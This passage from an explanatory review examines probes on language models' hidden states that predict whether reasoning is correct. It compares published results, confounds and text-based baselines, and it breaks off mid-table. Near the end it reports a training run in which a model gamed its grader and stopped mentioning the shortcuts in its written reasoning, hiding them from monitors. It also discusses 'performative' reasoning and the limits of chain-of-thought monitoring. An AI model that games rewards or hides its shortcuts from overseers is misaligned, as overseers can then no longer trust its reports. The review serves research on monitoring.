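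| 2 | (0.95, −0.78) | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

After two updates the probe separates the correct steps from the incorrect ones. The hidden states for which p is exactly 0.5 form a straight line, and p depends only on which side of the line a hidden state falls and how far away it is. When each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the line becomes a flat surface, and p depends on side and distance in the same way.

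A probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 examples, so only its accuracy on held-out problems is informative. Researchers often penalize large weights to limit overfitting.

### Curved boundaries and longer inputs

A linear probe fails if correctness depends on a combination of numbers. For example, steps might be right when two numbers have the same sign and wrong when the signs differ, and no straight line separates those cases. An MLP probe can handle them by adding a layer of its own:

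p = σ(w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each unit in the added layer defines a line, and together the lines can form a bent boundary. But the MLP needs more data, and its success is harder to interpret because the probe may be computing something that the model never did.

Other probes read more than one hidden state. Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens in a step reduces noise, but if only one token in 20 shows a sign of the error, the average dilutes that sign twentyfold. Averaging also loses the order of the tokens. A small transformer can keep the order and learn which positions matter, so it could in principle compare a number in step 3 with its source in step 2, but it has many more parameters to train than a linear probe.

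### Detecting wrong intermediate answers

Reasoning models write long traces in which they often reach an answer, doubt it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team that compared labels for PRMs) tested whether a model's hidden states show if the answer it just reached is correct. They used six open models, five of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on three mathematics datasets and the KnowLogic set of logic puzzles.

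To find the intermediate answers, they split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted any answer from each chunk and compared it with the reference. They merged each chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token. It was trained to predict whether the chunk's answer matched the reference, so a chunk like attempt B, with two errors that cancel, would count as correct.

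The results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B are typical of the smaller models. The baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the more common label, calculated here from the precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share that was actually correct, taken across groups of predictions with similar probabilities.

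| Dataset | AUROC | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 77% | 71% | 0.05 |
| MATH | 0.84 | 80% | 70% | 0.03 |
| AIME (competition problems) | 0.80 | 85% | 88% | 0.10 |
| KnowLogic | 0.67 | 62% | 55% | 0.07 |

The probe ranks mathematical answers fairly well, but on AIME it was less accurate than rejecting every answer would have been, because only about 12% were right. Larger models gave better results. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the probe's AUROC on AIME exceeded 0.9, although that test covered only 104 answers to 25 problems.

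The probes were well calibrated in most cases, with an ECE of 0.10 or less for 21 of the 24 model-dataset pairs. However, the probe for QwQ-32B on GSM8K had an ECE of 0.03 even though it accepted nearly every answer. A verifier that always outputs the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalizes this failure to distinguish them. On MATH, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's probe scored 0.14, while a constant prediction of 70% would score about 0.21.

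The signal is also fairly simple to read. Zhang and colleagues tried linear probes and MLPs with 16 or 32 hidden units, then chose the smallest of the ten probes that performed best on validation data. In 15 of the 24 cases, this was a linear probe.

A probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, did much worse on MATH than the probe on a reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to represent correctness when they train on long traces. That may be right, but the comparison was unequal because the Llama probe had one training example per problem, while the other had about six.

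### How early can success be predicted?

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the next answer would be right before the model had written it. They gave each paragraph the label of its chunk. Accuracy rose from about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk to 69% at the halfway mark, 74% at the 95% mark and a peak of 79% at the end. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths of the chunk.

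This is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because every chunk after the first follows an earlier answer to the same problem. If the model has written 43 and begins to double-check it, a probe can predict whether the next answer will be right by detecting whether 43 is right.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility by predicting success before the model wrote anything. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B once on each problem, without random sampling, and built balanced datasets of 10,000 training and 1,000 test examples, so guessing would be 50% accurate. For each layer, they trained an MLP probe with three hidden layers on the hidden state of the prompt's last token. As a text baseline, they trained BERT, a small, older language model, to make the same prediction from the question's wording. They then repeated the test with part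 of the trace added.

| Model and dataset | BERT, question only | Probe, question only | Probe, 50% of trace | Probe, 90% of trace | Probe, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama, Cn-k12 (school exams) | 66.2% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 67.4% | 80.2% |
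| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.9% |

Before the model generated any text, the probe beat BERT by 1.6 to 7.3 points. The smallest lead could be due to chance with 1,000 examples, but the probe led in all six cases. The best layers for Llama were mostly in the middle of the network, and layers 14 and 16 were among the top five on every dataset.

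On the Olympiad problems, Llama's probe predicted correctness no better from the full trace than from the question alone. No error exists before the first token, so predictions made at that point must be based on the problem, probably its difficulty. Length may also play a part. Afzal and colleagues stopped every response at 512 tokens, so the model probably failed more often on problems that need long solutions.

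On AQuA, by contrast, the probe's accuracy fell to 51.5% for Llama and 54.4% for Mistral after a tenth of the trace, perhaps because the trace was cut at an arbitrary token, whose hidden state mostly holds information about the next word. For Mistral, accuracy rose by almost 13 points over the last tenth of the trace. AQuA is multiple-choice, so the probe may have needed information about which option the model picked.

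### Ranking attempts at the same problem

To choose the best of several attempts, a verifier has to detect more than how difficult the problem is. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) introduces a probe for this task, called a hidden-state reward model. The probe takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of each step and reduces it to 256 numbers. A two-layer transformer then processes the sequence of steps, and the probe converts the average of its outputs to a single score. The probe has 2.1 to 3.4 million parameters, depending on the model it reads.

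The training loss compares attempts only within a problem. Let s be the score of an attempt, P the set of correct attempts at one problem and N the set of incorrect ones:

L = (1 / (|P| |N|)) Σᵢ∈P Σⱼ∈N log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

If a correct attempt scores 2 and a wrong one 1, the pair contributes 0.31 to the loss, or 1.31 if the scores are swapped. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, so HSRM can't reduce the loss by learning that a problem is easy. Problems that the model always or never solves drop out of training. On GSM8K, this loss gave a within-problem AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.687 for ordinary cross-entropy, which compares each attempt with its own label.

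Li and Zhu trained HSRM on 64 attempts per problem, labeled by whether the final answer was correct, and then had it choose among eight attempts at each new problem. Four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters generated the attempts, and the benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and OlympiadBench. HSRM matched or beat EORM, a text verifier with about 55 million parameters, in 15 of the 16 combinations of generator and benchmark. HSRM came close to Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM on GSM8K, but the PRM scored higher on the harder benchmarks, particularly AIME.

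HSRM also beat EORM in all six tests with Llama models. With Llama 3.1 8B, it picked a correct solution for 88.3% of GSM8K problems and 56.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 85.2% and 52.3% for EORM. At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 96.0% of GSM8K problems and 87.1% of MATH-500 problems, so on MATH-500 HSRM still often picked a wrong solution when a correct one was available.

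Simple rules often did almost as well as HSRM. For each of 16 pairings, Li and Zhu compared HSRM with the best of several such rules, such as choosing the shortest response or the one with the highest total log-probability. HSRM won 12 comparisons, tied two and lost two, and its largest lead was 2.4 points. The comparison favors the simple rules, since nobody would know in advance which one to use, but it suggests that HSRM's practical advantage over them is small.

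To see where HSRM's performance comes from, Li and Zhu varied its input, using Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K.

| Input | Best-of-8 accuracy | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 82.2% | 0.519 |
| Final hidden state, last layer | 86.1% | 0.691 |
| Hidden state at every step's end, last layer | 86.3% | 0.714 |
| Hidden state at every step's end, last four layers | 86.9% | 0.724 |
| Text and hidden states, last four layers | 86.2% | 0.707 |

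The final hidden state alone accounts for most of the improvement over text. The order of the steps seems to matter little, because in a separate test a version of HSRM that averages the steps' features did about as well as the transformer. This fits how language models work, since attention can already carry information from earlier steps into the final hidden state.

The text-only verifier's near-chance score doesn't show that the text lacks signs of error. Li and Zhu trained that verifier from scratch on attempts at a few hundred problems, so it had to learn to process mathematical text from those attempts alone, whereas HSRM's input comes from a model that could already process such text.

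Even with hidden states, it is hard to distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones at the same problem. In one set of tests on MATH-500, HSRM's within-problem AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.60 for the four Qwen3 models. These scores are far below those of Zhang and colleagues, who pooled answers to different problems.

### Why the end of a long trace is easier to read

Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, in which they write a long exploratory trace, then a marker, then a short, clean solution with the final answer. Li and Zhu trained one version of HSRM on the ends of all steps in the text, and another on only the ends of steps after the marker.

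| Generator, on MATH-500 | Input | Best-of-8 accuracy | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Whole text | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Final answer segment | 83.7% | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | Whole text | 86.3% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-4B | Final answer segment | 87.0% | 0.884 |

According to Li and Zhu, less input gives better predictions because a hidden state in the middle of thinking reflects what the model is considering at that moment, which it may later abandon. Suppose the model writes 48 − 15 = 31, adds 10 to get 41, then corrects the mistake and ends with 43. The final answer is right, so the whole trace is labeled "correct", including the steps where the model was working with a wrong number. By the final segment, the model has made its corrections, and its hidden states reflect the solution it settled on.

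HSRM probably makes the problem worse because it averages over all the steps, which gives a few informative steps at the end of a long trace little influence on the score. Zhang and colleagues avoided the mismatch by giving each intermediate answer its own label, which may be why they could read correctness in the middle of a trace.

For Qwen3-4B, best-of-8 accuracy rose by less than a point despite the much higher AUROC. A better ranking helps only on problems with both right and wrong attempts, and a model that is usually right has few such problems. The 0.884 figure may therefore also be based on few problems.

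### Scoring individual steps

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe to predict whether a single step is valid, which neither HSRM nor the probe of Zhang and colleagues does. For every token in the step, the probe takes either the hidden states from all layers or a combination of attention weights and logits. A small transformer processes these inputs, the probe averages the results over the step, and a two-layer classifier gives the probability that the step is correct. The whole probe has fewer than 10 million parameters. It did better than a simpler linear probe that scored each token separately.

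The training labels came from a judge that saw the correct answer, either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the steps. On three mathematics datasets, the probe trained on the model's own labels had an average AUPR of 0.498 at detecting wrong steps by Qwen3-8B, and the probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels had 0.488. The best PRM, with 7 billion parameters, had 0.514, maximum probability had 0.174 and random scores had 0.129. DeepSeek-R1 also labeled the test data, so a probe trained on its labels could have scored higher by reproducing its errors, but the probe trained on the model's own labels did just as well without that advantage.

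ReProbe and PRMs seem to detect partly different errors. Ni and colleagues combined the two scores with logistic regression and got a higher AUPR than either alone on all three datasets. On MATH, a PRM scored 0.586, a version of ReProbe 0.529 and the combination 0.613. The probe's weakest result came from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, where it matched the best PRM on MATH but scored 0.535 on GSM8K, compared with 0.930 for the PRM.

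### Scores with little or no training

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained classifier with two averages. For each trace, it subtracts the hidden states at the start of thinking from those at the end, at every layer. It then averages these differences over 10,000 correct traces and over 10,000 incorrect ones. CLUE classifies a new trace as correct if its difference is closer to the correct average. For example, if the correct average were (2, 0), the incorrect average (0, 1) and the new trace's difference (1.5, 0.5), the distances would be 0.71 and 1.58, so CLUE would classify the trace as correct. With one layer, this is equivalent to a linear probe whose boundary lies halfway between the averages. CLUE needs labelled traces but no gradient descent.

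On AIME 2024, CLUE correctly classified 80.9% of solutions by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o as a judge that saw only the text after the thinking. For a stronger model, Polaris-4B, CLUE's accuracy was 81.1%, but 79.2% of that model's solutions were correct, so accepting all of them would have been nearly as accurate. CLUE can also rank attempts by their distance from the "correct" average. For the smaller model, a majority vote among the 16 best-ranked attempts solved 21 of the 30 AIME problems (70.0%), compared with 17 (56.7%) for a vote among all 64.

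Liang and colleagues found that CLUE worked better on two models trained with reinforcement learning than on two trained to imitate example solutions. They suggest that reinforcement learning separates correct from incorrect reasoning in the hidden states because it penalizes failures and imitation does not. However, Zhang and colleagues got good results from distilled models, which learn by imitation. The information may be present in both kinds of model but too subtle in some for a comparison of averages to detect.

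Two other scores need no labels at all. The score in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* averages the hidden states over a response's tokens at each layer, then follows the average as it moves from layer to layer. M is the length of a move between layers and A is the angle between the hidden states before and after it. The subscript "total" refers to the direct move from the first hidden state to the last, and L is the number of layers:

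CoE-R = (1/L) Σ (M / M_total − A / A_total)

In a two-layer model, the average hidden state might go from (1, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 1). Each move has length 1, which is 0.71 of the direct distance of 1.41, and each angle is half of the total, so the score is 0.71 − 0.5 = 0.21. If the path went through (2, 2) instead, the angles would be the same but the moves would be longer, and the score would be 1.08. The paths of correct responses tended to have longer detours and smaller relative changes of angle. Wang and colleagues compare this to slow, deliberate human thinking, but the analogy doesn't explain why the geometry should track correctness.

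A variant called CoE-C, which combines the lengths and angles as complex numbers, is less sensitive to extreme values. Its average AUROC over seven models was 0.75 in mathematics, compared with 0.66 for entropy, and between 0.64 and 0.65 in the other three domains. On one model, Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R had a mathematics AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than guessing. A user without labels could not tell that the pattern had reversed.

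Bi, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Kinetics*, adapted the idea to reasoning models. They average over only the tokens of the thinking trace and compute

E = Σ (τ + κ) − γH

where τ is the size of each move between layers, κ is how much the move differs from the one before, H is the entropy of the model's output and γ is a constant that puts the terms on a similar scale. Despite its name, this "energy" is unrelated to the energy score computed from logits. With a distilled Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, it had an AUROC of 0.76 on GSM8K, compared with 0.71 for CoE-R and 0.68 for entropy. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, all of these scores were close to chance for the same model.

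The choice of tokens also mattered here. Using only the last token of the thinking trace lowered the GSM8K result to 0.72, and including the final answer in the average lowered it to 0.71. HSRM, by contrast, did best on the final answer alone. The best position can differ between the methods because Bi and colleagues measure how an average moves through the layers, whereas HSRM learns from labels which patterns to detect.

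## Do hidden states reveal errors that the text does not?

Yuan and colleagues argue that language models detect their own reasoning errors internally while expressing confidence in the result. They conclude that checking written reasoning is unreliable for safety monitoring because the text shows no signs of the errors. Their main evidence is that a probe on hidden states predicts failure much better than a text classifier does. However, a more capable reader might find signs of error in the text that the classifier missed.

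### Hidden from which reader?

A model computes its hidden states from its weights and the text so far, so anyone with both can run the model over a finished trace and get the same hidden states, apart from small rounding differences. As Subhnil and colleagues note, a probe on hidden states therefore can't beat the best possible predictor that reads the text.

That predictor may be hard to build, though. The number 3,127 determines its prime factors, 53 and 59, but finding them takes work, and hidden states can save a verifier similar work. To spot the error in 48 − 15 = 31, a reader has to subtract, which a classifier that counts words can't do. A probe may not need to subtract, because the model's layers may already have computed something close to the right answer. A probe's lead over a text classifier therefore measures how much more easily the probe extracts the information, and a better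 text classifier would reduce that lead.

This argument applies only if the reader has the whole trace. If a company shows its users only a summary of the reasoning, the hidden states can contain information that the users can't recover from it.

Whether the text reveals an error depends on the reader, as one of Yuan and colleagues' examples shows. Qwen2.5-3B is asked how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 liters a day. It correctly calculates 260 liters a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7 and rates its confidence at 5 out of 5. The probe gives the trace an error score of 0.932. Anyone who knows that a week has seven days can find the mistake in the second step, although Yuan and colleagues write that no surface-level cues distinguish this trace from a correct one.

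They also report that 65% of wrong traces combine a stated confidence of at least 4 with an error score above 0.5, and they call these traces unfaithful. But the confidence rating is only the model's answer to one question about the trace. A high rating for a wrong trace shows that the model is bad at rating itself, and the error may still be plain in the text. The probe's score also doesn't show that the model detected the error, because the probe was trained on labels that the model never had, and the model may not use the pattern that the probe found.

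### Two estimates of the gap

Yuan et al. and Subhnil et al. each compared a probe with a text classifier at predicting whether a trace ends in the right answer. The two groups got similar AUROCs from their probes but not from their text classifiers.

| | Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Subhnil and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Subhnil and colleagues, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier's input | word frequencies in the first step | eleven measures of the whole trace | eleven measures of the whole trace |
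| Probe | 0.787 | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text classifier | 0.590 | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe's lead | 0.197 | 0.035 | 0.036 |

Before evaluating their probe, Subhnil and colleagues decided to count it as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline without hidden states by at least 0.05. It fell short for both models. Its lead is small but probably real, since the 95% interval for the 4B model runs from 0.032 to 0.039.

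The lead in Yuan and colleagues' study is more than five times as large, probably largely because the text classifier received only the words of the first step. The hidden state at the end of that step also depends on the question, so the probe could use the question's difficulty, which could only be inferred from one step of text in the classifier's case. The first step may also contain no error, as in attempt A at the pen problem.

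Subhnil and colleagues' text classifier combines many small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the earlier ones. Its inputs include how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and the number and length of sentences. None of them measures whether a calculation is right.

The probe's lead also depended on the type of classifier used as the baseline. A logistic regression on the same eleven measures had AUROCs of 0.755 for the 4B model and 0.738 for the 8B model. Against this weaker baseline, the probe would have led by 0.059 and 0.071, and would have passed the threshold for both models.

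Subhnil and colleagues then gave the text classifier the probe's score as an extra input. The classifier's AUROC rose by 0.037 for one model and 0.041 for the other, to about 0.81 for both, which is hardly better than the probe alone. The probe therefore seems to capture nearly all the useful information in the eleven measures and a little more.

Both sides of the comparison could be stronger. A language model that checks the mathematics can get more information from a trace than eleven measures can. In Ni and colleagues' tests, the best PRM read only the text and detected wrong steps slightly better than ReProbe, although it had about 700 times as many parameters. A text-only model can also be too weak for a fair comparison. The text-only version of HSRM, for example, had to learn to process mathematics from scratch.

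Because of an alignment mistake, the probe read each step up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the traces, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step. A correctly aligned probe might have a larger lead, but Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with corrected positions.

### Small samples and an unexplained difference

Subhnil and colleagues sampled 144,000 traces from each model and evaluated the probe on about 120,000 of them. Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on 100 problems and tested the first-step version on 89 traces. The 95% interval for its AUROC is 0.634 to 0.840. They give no interval for the text classifier, but its AUROC of 0.590 on 200 traces has a margin of error of about 0.08 by a standard approximation. The true gap between the probe and the text classifier could be much smaller than 0.197, or somewhat larger.

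The paper also reports two very different results for the same probe task. The probe read the last token of complete traces by Qwen2.5-3B and had an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 problems but 0.80 on the set of 89, a difference the paper doesn't explain. Chance is an unlikely cause, because another score with an AUROC of 0.80 on the 89 traces had an interval of 0.70 to 0.88, which excludes 0.95.

The difference affects one of the paper's main claims, that the first step alone gives 98% of full-trace performance (0.787 compared with 0.80). If the full-trace figure is 0.95, the first step gives only about 63% of the improvement over chance.

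Unfinished responses might explain the higher figure. Yuan and colleagues told the models to give the answer on the last line, and they list limits of 512 and 1,024 new tokens in their settings. A response that hits the limit has no answer line and counts as wrong. Its last hidden state comes from the middle of a solution, and a probe could easily tell that state from one at the end of an answer.

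The results across models fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the training problems, compared with 65% for the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, which suggests that many of its failures weren't failures of reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B also had the highest probe AUROC of the nine models, at 0.977. All five models with AUROCs above 0.9 solved at most 53% of the problems. Yuan and colleagues instead suggest that mid-sized models make fewer errors, but that these are less systematic and so harder to separate from correct responses. They don't report how many responses reached the limit, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

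### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Problem difficulty is a confound because it predicts correctness without being a sign of an error in the trace. To control for it, Yuan and colleagues sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems and kept only the problems that had both right and wrong attempts. They measured the gap between right and wrong attempts with Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation.

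The last column of the table gives an approximate AUROC, calculated from d as Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. The formula assumes that both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, so the values are only a guide.

| Model | Problems with both outcomes | Average error score, right attempts | Average error score, wrong attempts | Cohen's d | Approximate AUROC |
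|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | – | – | −0.30 | 0.42 |

In three models, wrong attempts scored clearly higher than right attempts at the same problem, so difficulty can't explain the whole signal. The gap was tiny in the 14B model. In the distilled reasoning model, right attempts scored higher, though with only 14 problems this could easily be chance. For Qwen2.5-3B, an AUROC of 0.95 across problems corresponds to roughly 0.65 among attempts at the same problem. Yuan and colleagues also found that choosing among attempts by probe score worked little better than choosing at random, which is consistent with the lower AUROC.

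In the 3B model, the probe separated right from wrong traces most clearly at the first step, which also suggests that it was detecting the difficulty of the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the average scores of right and wrong traces grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace, as it should if the probe detects errors as they happen.

This comparison controls for difficulty, but Yuan and colleagues didn't run their text classifier on these repeated attempts, so it doesn't show whether the remaining signal is missing from the text. That would require testing both verifiers on the same pairs of attempts.

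### Subtracting what other variables predict

Another control works when the data contain only a few attempts per problem. The researcher fits a regression that predicts the probe's score from the suspected confounds, subtracts the prediction, and evaluates what is left. For example, if a probe assigns log odds of 2.0 to a trace, and traces of that length average 1.5, the control keeps only the remaining 0.5, so detecting length doesn't count toward the probe's measured performance.

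Subhnil and colleagues removed five variables in this way: trace length, the problem's difficulty rating, the problem's source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 for the 4B model and from 0.809 to 0.722 for the 8B model, so it kept most of its advantage over chance.

The signal that remains after this control may still include difficulty, because the difficulty rating came mostly from the dataset and a problem with a low rating may still be hard for a particular model. The control can also discard useful evidence. If mistakes tend to make a model's traces longer, subtracting length removes some of the evidence of error. Subhnil and colleagues didn't apply the same control to their text classifier, so the probe's lead after the subtraction is unknown.

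They also checked whether the probe does better when training and test traces share problems. When 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with a training trace, the AUROC was 0.817 for both models, barely higher than with separate problems. Recognizing particular problems seems to matter little, but a probe can still detect difficulty in problems absent from its training data.

### Format can look like reasoning

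A probe may also detect which dataset a question came from. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, using a probe for the type of reasoning a question requires rather than for correctness. They took 250 questions from each of three datasets, which they treated as examples of deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy from Qwen3-14B's hidden state at the end of the prompt.

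But each type came from only one dataset, so the probe could have succeeded by recognizing the dataset's vocabulary or layout. For instance, the abduction questions had two answer options, while the others had four. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove the effects of the dataset, the number of options and the response length from the hidden states. The probe's accuracy then fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains all of the original accuracy.

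The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Dataset and reasoning type coincide exactly, so removing everything that the dataset predicts also removes everything that the type predicts. A linear probe's accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model represented types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their control may remove signal, and suggest a test that removes only the effects of the number of options and the length. They do establish that the 100% accuracy is not evidence for separate kinds of reasoning. To find such evidence, researchers would need questions of different types in the same format.

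Mixed datasets cause a similar problem for correctness probes. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of traces from an easy dataset, where 10% are wrong, and a hard one, where 60% are wrong. A probe that only detects which dataset a trace came from, and gives the hard one a higher error score, would have an AUROC of 0.77. This is close to many published results for correctness probes, although the probe can't tell right from wrong within either dataset. Researchers can check for this by reporting results for each dataset separately, or by testing a baseline that uses only the dataset's name.

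### When the model reads its own text

A text reader can also be weak because its instructions restrict it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied how early in a trace it is possible to predict a model's final answer. They ran two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which require graduate-level science. They cut each trace off at many points and compared three methods:

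- An attention probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states so far, with weights that it learns, and predicts one of the four options.
- Forced answering makes the reasoning model choose an option immediately, and uses its probabilities for the four letters.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial trace and predicts which option the model will choose.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. When R1 was asked to explain the term "New World Order", the probe gave the eventual answer more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

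The effect was measured as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over a trace. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder questions, the accuracy of the monitor reading the written reasoning rose at nearly the same rate as the probe's. For gpt-oss-120B, the difference was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

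The monitor's instructions explain part of the gap on easy questions. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" unless the text showed a clear leaning. This suited their aim of testing whether a trace openly commits to an answer, but it doesn't test everything a reader could infer. On an easy question that R1 will probably get right, a monitor that solved the question could often predict R1's answer without reading the trace.

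Forced answering is a more revealing comparison because it is an output-based method in which the reasoning model itself answers from the same partial text the monitor is given. Early in R1's MMLU traces, when forced answering and the probe disagreed, forced answering was right more often. The text and the model's ability to continue it were therefore enough to recover the information, even though the monitor had not reported it.

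The probe's design matters just as much. On R1's MMLU traces, the attention probe's accuracy averaged 88% over all positions, while that of a linear probe on single tokens averaged 32%, barely better than chance. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the hidden states contained no information about the answer.

The text did contain some signs of R1's uncertainty. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations occurred 0.020 times per step in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher, and 0.045 times per step in other traces. Subhnil and colleagues' text classifier counts similar behaviors.

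These results concern the answer that a model will give, which may be wrong. In attempt A, a probe that predicted 41 from the start would count as a success, although the correct answer is 43. If a model commits to an answer early, later steps may not have influenced that answer, but this doesn't show that the model has detected an error.

### Training can remove signs from the text

How much a reader can learn from a trace also depends on how the developer trained the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. The run was small and did not produce a released model.

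During training, terms related to reward hacking, or gaming the grading, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

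Hacks are deliberate shortcuts, whereas a model can't choose to stop mentioning a subtraction error it hasn't noticed. Still, a text verifier that learned to look for admissions in the reasoning would have become less reliable during this run. A probe might have done better, but the results Cheng quotes don't include one. Signs of hacking also remained in the solutions, where Google found them without using hidden states.

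## Can a probe tell what kind of failure occurred, and where?

A low correctness score suggests that a trace is wrong, but doesn't indicate what to do about it. If the problem is too hard for the model, the developer needs a stronger one. If the model can solve the problem but failed on this attempt, sampling again may be enough. If it made a mistake partway through, it could keep the steps before the mistake and continue from there. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether hidden states can be used to distinguish these cases and locate the mistake.

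### Three types of failure

To classify an incorrect trace, they measure the rollout rate p̂ₜ (the share of fresh continuations that succeed) after chosen steps t. Because the rate can drop to zero and recover, they also define the best reachable value, which is the highest rate at step t or any later step:

V*ₜ = max p̂ₛ over all s ≥ t

This value can only fall or stay level as the trace goes on. Step 0 is the question before any reasoning. An incorrect trace is

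- a capability gap if the best reachable value is 0.1 or less at step 0,
- a near miss if the value stays above 0.1 to the end, so that a fresh continuation still sometimes succeeds from the last point checked,
- a PIT (the paper's term) if the value starts above 0.1 and later falls to 0.1 or less. The first step at which it does so is the failing step.

Here is an invented trace with eight rollouts at each point.

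| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rollouts | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rollout rate | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All eight rollouts fail after step 2, but two succeed after step 3, so step 4 is the failing step. An older rule, which takes the first step with the lowest success rate, would give step 2. The two rules gave the same step for only 15% of the 4B model's PITs and 13% of the 8B model's.

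Subhnil and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. They ran eight rollouts after steps 0, 1 and 2 and after every second step after that, then rechecked some points with 16. A success rate of 0.1 or less means no successes in eight rollouts, or at most one in 16.

Some of the capability gaps may be problems that the model could solve with a higher token limit, since each rollout stopped at 4,096 tokens and the original traces could run to about 16,000. Bulut found that, on one set of problems, the small reasoning model Ministral-3 3B solved 45% from scratch with a 4,096-token limit and 79% with an 8,192-token limit. Gemma-4 E4B, another small model, solved between 10% and 12% with either limit.

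### Which failures the confidence probe misses

This test uses the probe that Subhnil and colleagues compared with text measures. They trained it on final answers, and here they count an incorrect trace as missed if, at the final step, the probe gives it at least a 50% chance of being correct. The shares of PITs and near misses below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Failure type | Share of incorrect traces, 4B | Share of incorrect traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
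|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| PIT | 39% | 38% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
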